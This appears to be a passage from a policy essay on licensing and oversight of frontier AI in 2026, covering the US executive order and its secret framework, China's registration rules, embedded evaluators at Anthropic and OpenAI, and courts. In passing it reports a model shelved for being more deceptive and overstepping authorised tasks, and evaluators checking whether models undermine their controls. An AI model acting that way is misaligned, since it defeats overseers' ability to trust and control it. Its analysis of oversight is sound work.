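| The data centre | The number of chips and who can reach them | What the chips are doing |
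| The training run | Planned compute, data and safeguards | Abilities that nobody predicted, and later improvements that need little compute |
| Internal use | Tests of the finished model | Accidents during training and testing |
| Release | Tests, plus the company's own experience with the model | Months of internal use, and theft of the weights |

An authority has little evidence about a model early on, but if it waits for more, its decision may come too late to prevent harm. Even a licence for internal use might not have covered the break-ins of 2026, most of which happened during training and testing, unless it counted a test with internet access as use. A developer licence would have covered them, because an authority could have made secure test environments a condition of doing any frontier work.

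Most proposals use training compute to decide who needs a licence. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts compute as a first filter because a developer knows the figure in advance, but not as a measure of danger. A company can plan a training run to stay just under the limit. De Mooy also points out that the danger may come from many models working together, and an authority could license each one without ever examining what they do as a group.

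### Proposals since 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate hearing that he would create an agency to issue and revoke licences for AI work above a certain level of capability. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before companies released a model widely. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license the most advanced models, but Congress did not create one. By May 2025 Altman had changed his position and told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

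The most detailed early proposal was *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. They gave three reasons why frontier models need special rules: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models spread quickly. They wanted experts to write safety standards, developers to register and report to the government, and an authority to enforce the standards, which it might do by licensing the release of models and perhaps later their development. They warned that licensing could slow innovation and help established companies.

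Haydn Belfield's scheme adds an international agency to national licensing. A national authority would assess the risks of a large training run and approve it in advance, collect reports on how data centres use their chips, and check the model again before release. The international agency would certify each country's system, so it would not have to examine every model itself. A country without a certified system could not import advanced chips. The import ban would give governments a reason to join, but only while they cannot make or smuggle in enough chips.

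### Objections and replies

Licences tend to favour large companies, because the paperwork costs about the same for a project of any size. If an application cost $10 million, it would add 2% to the cost of a $500 million model and 50% to the cost of a $20 million one. A compute threshold would exempt most small developers, and the FDA already waives its fee of more than $4 million for a small company's first drug. It is harder to stop large companies from influencing the authority itself. Like the FAA, an AI authority might rely on the companies' engineers because it could not afford to hire enough of its own.

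The authority would have to decide on an open model before anyone published its weights. Supporters of open models fear that a cautious official would always refuse, because nobody can prove that a model is safe in everyone's hands. Instead of requiring such proof, the authority could assess how much danger a model adds beyond that of the models already available. A model weaker than last year's open models would then pass easily. In the United States, developers might argue in court that publishing weights is speech, which the government can rarely block in advance.

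The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows what standard a model should meet. The FAA expects aircraft designers to show that a catastrophic failure will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. AI has no comparable figure, and nobody could measure one reliably yet. A licensing authority could require a safety case and judge whether it was convincing, but two competent officials might reach opposite decisions about the same model. Without a clear standard, the authority could approve everything or favour companies it liked, and outsiders would struggle to prove it.

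Companies might also move to countries that don't require licences. They would gain little if the licence covered sales, because they would still need one to sell in the country they left, just as foreign drug makers need the FDA's approval to sell in America. But a sales licence would not cover a model that a company trained abroad and used only internally. Belfield's restrictions on chip imports would address that gap.

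### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of how well they can hack. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government.

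The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, such as companies that run power grids or banks, so the public could wait much longer. Some reports wrongly describe the 30 days as a review before public release.

The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the president would have needed a new law or an existing legal power to create one, and the order did not invoke any such power.

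The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out several possible gaps. A major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks. The test covers only cyber abilities, so it would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but good at designing pathogens. Files on the most capable models would also be an attractive target for spies.

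### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and on 3 August an official said the framework had been ready by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials discussed it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The officials told the companies they would not publish the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about.

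Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people who said that the framework exempts models with published weights. At about the same time, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering including them.

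The exemption is defensible while open models are weaker than the best closed ones, and American officials could not make a Chinese developer take part anyway. But if an open model caught up, it would still be exempt from review, even though its developer could not withdraw it after release as a company can with a closed model.

On 9 September, 28 groups, ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to publish the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but wanted to see the standards, the requirements and how the process works. They argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needed the framework to write its own law. Gold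 (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions.

The group Protect Democracy had already sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. The government replied on 30 October that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. It cited grounds including national security, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of official advice. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) found no court ruling on those grounds, and the White House has apparently not published the framework since.

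The government had to list the records it was withholding, which include a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could use a covered model before its release. The earliest message is from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were approving partners before they had settled the rules. When Protect Democracy asked for records of the scheme's legal authority, the government pointed to a single document, a draft of an executive order from May.

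### Is it a licence in practice?

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's newest Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted 19 days. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for a limited launch when the company had planned an open one. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the model came out the next day.

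The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the scheme is voluntary only in name. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and every later developer knows about it too. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a persistent critic of Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already reached the same conclusion. It described the order as creating an involuntary approval system whose requirements were unknown even to the administration. Saif Khan, an adviser under President Biden, called the approvals "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

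The government also gained influence over who gets early access. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed approval for their lists of early users, which they previously chose themselves. The White House maintained that taking part was voluntary. The government's own list of withheld records supports CNBC's account, since it describes messages about partners "cleared" for access.

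As far as is known, the framework does not require permission for anything, and OpenAI could apparently have refused the request without breaking any law. But the government took one company's models off the market, and another company delayed a launch when officials asked. The scheme therefore worked much like a licence for releasing the best closed models that summer, though there is no sign that it did so for training or internal use.

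It lacked most of what makes a licence predictable:

| | Drug approval in the United States | The 2026 AI framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Every company that wants to sell a new drug | Companies that choose to take part |
| Standard | Public law and guidance | A classified test and unpublished rules |
| If time runs out | Human trials may begin after 30 days without an objection | Unknown |
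| Decisions | The FDA publishes approvals and, since 2025, many rejections | The government withholds its messages about partners |
| Appeal | Within the agency, then in court | No published procedure |

The AI framework could name the abilities that lead to a review and still keep the test questions secret. De Mooy gives the example of export controls, which for decades set public limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. A company could look up the limit and know whether it needed permission. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, also distinguished the rules from the tests, telling the Daily Signal that he saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

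De Mooy would also let a company release its model when the time ran out, unless officials named a legal power to stop it and gave reasons. The public would learn each year how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. The trend in 2026 was toward less disclosure. De Mooy cites a report that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told its AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its model assessments.

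In the United States, California can make an AI developer publish its safety framework but cannot stop a release. The federal government has stopped a release, but without publishing its rules. Drug regulators can block a product and also publish the rules they apply. Licensing gives the public control only if people can see how officials use their power and a court or legislature can correct them.

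The secrecy also makes abuse harder to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. No one has reported anything like this, but the withheld messages are the records that would reveal it. The Center concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

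### China's registration system

China has had formal controls for longer. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots, must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator.

The company first tests its own model. Under a 2024 technical standard, it must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The first group of risks concerns content that violates "core socialist values". The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject. The company sends its results to the regulator's provincial office,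 which can test the model itself before passing the application to Beijing.

Under Chinese law this is registration, not licensing, but a company cannot launch its service until the process is complete. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes it as a registration process that became a licensing regime. It warns that the same could happen in the United States, because a government that can keep a company from earning revenue can demand concessions, including limits on what a model may output.

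China's regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, and it publishes their names. In this respect, China's system is more open than the American framework, whose list of approved partners is secret. But the public cannot see why the regulator rejected a service, and Chinese companies have little chance of challenging a decision in an independent court. The rules also exempt research and internal use, so they control what the public can read more than they control the development of human-level AI.

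### The British argument against acting alone

Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the "handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". But in December 2026, a British minister argued that one country cannot legislate on AI alone. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, but it relies on the developers' cooperation.

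The minister is right about some risks. A British licence could not stop an American company from training a dangerous model in Texas, and if the model escaped or someone stole it, Britain would suffer along with everyone else. But the argument is weaker as a reason to have no law, because China, the European Union and several American states have made rules without waiting for a treaty. Britain also has more direct power over frontier development than most countries, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

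Countries can also act alone within their borders. After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and Britain banned it the next day, while the FAA still considered it safe to fly. The United States grounded it on 13 March.

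## Who outside a company can check its decisions or stop it?

The authorities that grounded the 737 MAX had the legal power to do so. Most outsiders who check AI companies have no legal power to stop them, even when they know a lot about what happens inside.

Suppose an outside evaluator is working at Heron's developer when the company decides to let Heron run unattended for a week. If she can read the test results, she has access to information. If the company must answer her objection before it goes ahead, she has a right to object. If Heron stays off until she agrees, she has the power to stop the run. People often have one of these without the others. For example, an engineer who has seen everything may only be able to resign, while a judge can halt a project after reading a few hundred pages of evidence.

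### Three questions for AI companies

Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote *Who Can Say No?* about this gap. In their view, nobody controls an AI system unless some identifiable person can notice serious trouble, object to a decision, and halt and undo it, and would pay a price for failing to act. They want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

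1. Who inside can say no, and who answers for a yes?
2. Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI builds AI too fast for anyone to check?

An answer counts only if it names a person, a date and a number that someone else could measure, and describes a time when someone stopped the work or tested the power to stop it in front of independent observers. A company that has never stopped anything can still pass by saying so. "Our safety board reviews every release" fails because it includes none of the four. Heron's developer could pass by naming its head of safety and the date she gained the power to halt training, and saying that nobody has yet tested that power. It would also report that staff challenged 6 of the year's 40 major decisions and that 2 changed as a result.

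The paper proposes three measures to make such answers possible. Companies would record each important decision before acting on it, including who made it and who objected. An independent team inside each company, paid from a common fund, could halt very large training runs, releases of very capable models, and agents operating outside a sealed test environment. Each company would also publish how long a model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it, along with a rule about which checks must finish before the next step. If Heron's successor took two months to build and four to check, the company could finish a third model before reviewers finished checking the second.

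A company could publish its records and timings without anyone's agreement, but it would need a contract to give outsiders the power to stop it. Because a company can withdraw from a contract, Rosenbacke and colleagues think lasting control needs a law.

### How much do fifty older mechanisms prove?

The paper lists fifty older ways of saying no or checking someone's work, from the football referee to the cord that lets a Toyota worker stop the production line. It reports that almost all of them began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. This is the paper's main historical reason for expecting one company's first step to grow into something larger.

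The list does not establish that. It describes each idea and cites a law, case or book, but rarely explains who acted first or what followed. Some of the mechanisms needed several parties from the start. Two superpowers had to sign the 1987 missile treaty, and an international committee sets the rules on bank capital. Others began with legislation, such as the 1966 American law behind car recalls. A legislature can count as one party acting alone, but that is a stronger argument for passing a law than for voluntary publication.

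Rosenbacke and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate principles, and they accept that the examples are not evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. The examples include some failures, such as the auditor that approved Enron's accounts while Enron was paying it millions. But they leave out most attempts, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

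Bank supervision, which Dario Amodei used as the model for Anthropic's evaluators, is a more useful comparison. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that Anthropic's plan lacks three things that make bank supervision work: the bank cannot cut off the supervisor's pay, the supervisor can follow warnings with orders, and the supervisor can ultimately freeze a product or withdraw a licence. Even bank supervision can fail. Swiss supervisors had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used their strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

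### Evaluators at Anthropic

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators would have had to be inside the company. Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman matched the promise. Anthropic has done more than OpenAI to keep it.

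Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work on these terms. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and uses the company's equipment and offices. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. The company cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in set categories such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

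METR had already been studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

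METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version of Anthropic's report said that AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version, which METR read, said the factor was plausibly higher than 2.

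That is a benefit of access, because outsiders without it could not have compared the two versions. But METR published its view on 5 November, 113 days after the date it concerned, and the published terms do not oblige Anthropic to act on it.

Readers also have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. For this work Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers, which is a serious concern if companies are racing. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused to supply the missing material but accepted that this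 makes METR's work hard to verify.

In September, Gyges (2026) predicted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would be too small, too dependent and too close to the industry to restrain Anthropic. METR is not short of money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. It acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, but its public disagreement in November counts against the idea that it is too friendly to object. Gyges's other criticism, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, is harder to answer.

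### Evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

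These terms are much narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether they may see more, and can request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was used only internally, so Transluce could report a similar discovery to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to the public.

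Conversations with staff are restricted too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

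OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Those are reasonable points about a pilot. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, and the terms of the arrangements support that conclusion.

### Employees who object

Employees usually know more than visiting evaluators do. Jacob Coxon, who worked on the initial training of models at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI companies were racing towards systems that improve themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads tests of alignment methods there, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A resignation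 can attract attention, but the project continues and the company loses an internal critic.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

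Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the investigation. A company that holds dangerous secrets needs rules about sharing them, and a safety researcher can break those rules. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI punished the kind of contact that outside evaluation depends on. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect staff who raise concerns in good faith. OpenAI says in a description of the policy that employees may report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. METR is an outside evaluator, not a government agency, so this statement does not cover reports to it. California's statutory protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators either.

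Employees have far more power when they act together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its formal authority to dismiss Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees overruled the board by threatening to leave, and he was back within five days.

### What the federal government can demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can force a company to hand over evidence. It confirmed in mid-October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, in an investigation that began in the summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Axios, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the investigation could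 be costly and could change how it designs its models.

The FTC can use its ordinary powers to have a model deleted or its use restricted. In 2021 the photo company Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition models after the FTC accused it of misleading users about their pictures. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. Both companies settled, and both cases concerned harm to consumers.

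These powers would be harder to use against a dangerous model that its developer has described honestly. The FTC would have to show that the company's conduct was unfair, meaning that it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. A model that a company uses only internally may have no consumers.

A White House task force led by Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, is considering what the government should do next. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, which would end in mid-February 2027. It has asked the president's science advisers to assess three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use technology, and the control and accountability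 of models. It has apparently made no recommendations yet. For now, officials influence a launch mainly through the voluntary review before release.

### Courts and liability

A court can order a company to produce documents, pay damages or stop doing something. Someone has to sue first, usually a person the company has already harmed. Under ordinary negligence law, that person must show that the company's carelessness caused the harm. The strict liability that Aguirre proposes would remove the need to prove carelessness.

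Existing law applies to AI companies. After a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself, his mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbot he had used heavily. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, including claims that the chatbot was a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided who was at fault.

The threat of paying damages can make a company careful in advance, but it works badly for catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $5 billion. If the company could pay at most $500 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is only $500 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, although the precaution would be worth it for everyone else. Compulsory insurance could narrow that gap, if any insurer would offer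 enough cover.

### Could shareholders exercise control?

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that private companies should build human-level AI and that people and governments everywhere should be able to buy shares in them. Foreign governments would then share in the profits and have some control, which might give them less reason to race. The country where a company is based could still block dangerous development or products, but would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares.

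Bostrom compares open investment with a project owned by the US government, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they alone owned the project, in equal parts, the coefficient would be 0.96. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's existing stock ownership, so open investment would be somewhat less unequal.

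The comparison is more convincing for profits than for control. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote each and others, which might go to founders, carry 1,000. If the 1,000-vote shares made up 1% of the total and founders held all of them and no others, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer votes to be widely spread, but people who control a successful company rarely give up that control voluntarily.

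Investors also tend to profit from speed. Rosenbacke and colleagues note this but still ask large funds to put the three questions to AI companies before investing. A pension fund that owns part of almost every large company has some reason to listen, because a disaster caused by one AI company would damage its other holdings.

### The model that OpenAI stopped itself

In the clearest case of a model being stopped that autumn, OpenAI itself decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

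This decision probably cost OpenAI money and is good evidence that internal tests can block a launch. It partly meets the standard in *Who Can Say No?*, since the company stopped the launch and a named person explained the decision. But the public does not know who made the decision, how far the model fell short, or whether staff kept using the model internally. If OpenAI's managers had decided to release the model anyway, the company's outside evaluators could not have stopped them.

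A board committee can halt a release at OpenAI under terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured when the company restructured in October 2025. This committee, which will receive Transluce's full report, is the closest thing OpenAI has to an independent body that can stop it. It is only partly independent, because it belongs to the foundation that controls the company.

| Body | What it can see | Whom it may tell | What it can compel |
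|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and staff, much as Anthropic's own risk team can | The public, after redactions | Nothing |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI, and the public within agreed limits | Nothing |
| Employees | Their own work and much of their colleagues' | Managers and some authorities with legal protection, others at their own risk | Nothing alone, though a mass threat to leave can work |
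| House of Commons committee | What the company agrees to supply | The public | Little in practice from an American company |
| Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony it demands | Courts, and the public once it brings or settles a case | Evidence, and changes to products through a settlement or court order |
| White House task force | What developers and advisers tell it | The White House | Nothing, as far as is known |
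| US review before release | Models that companies submit | Other agencies and approved partners | Nothing formally, though officials delayed a launch in 2026 |
| Courts | Evidence from the parties | The public, except for sealed material | Documents, damages and orders to stop |
| Shareholders | What the company discloses to investors | Anyone | A change of directors, if they have enough votes |
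| OpenAI's board committee | Internal safety work and unredacted findings | The rest of the board | A halt to a release |
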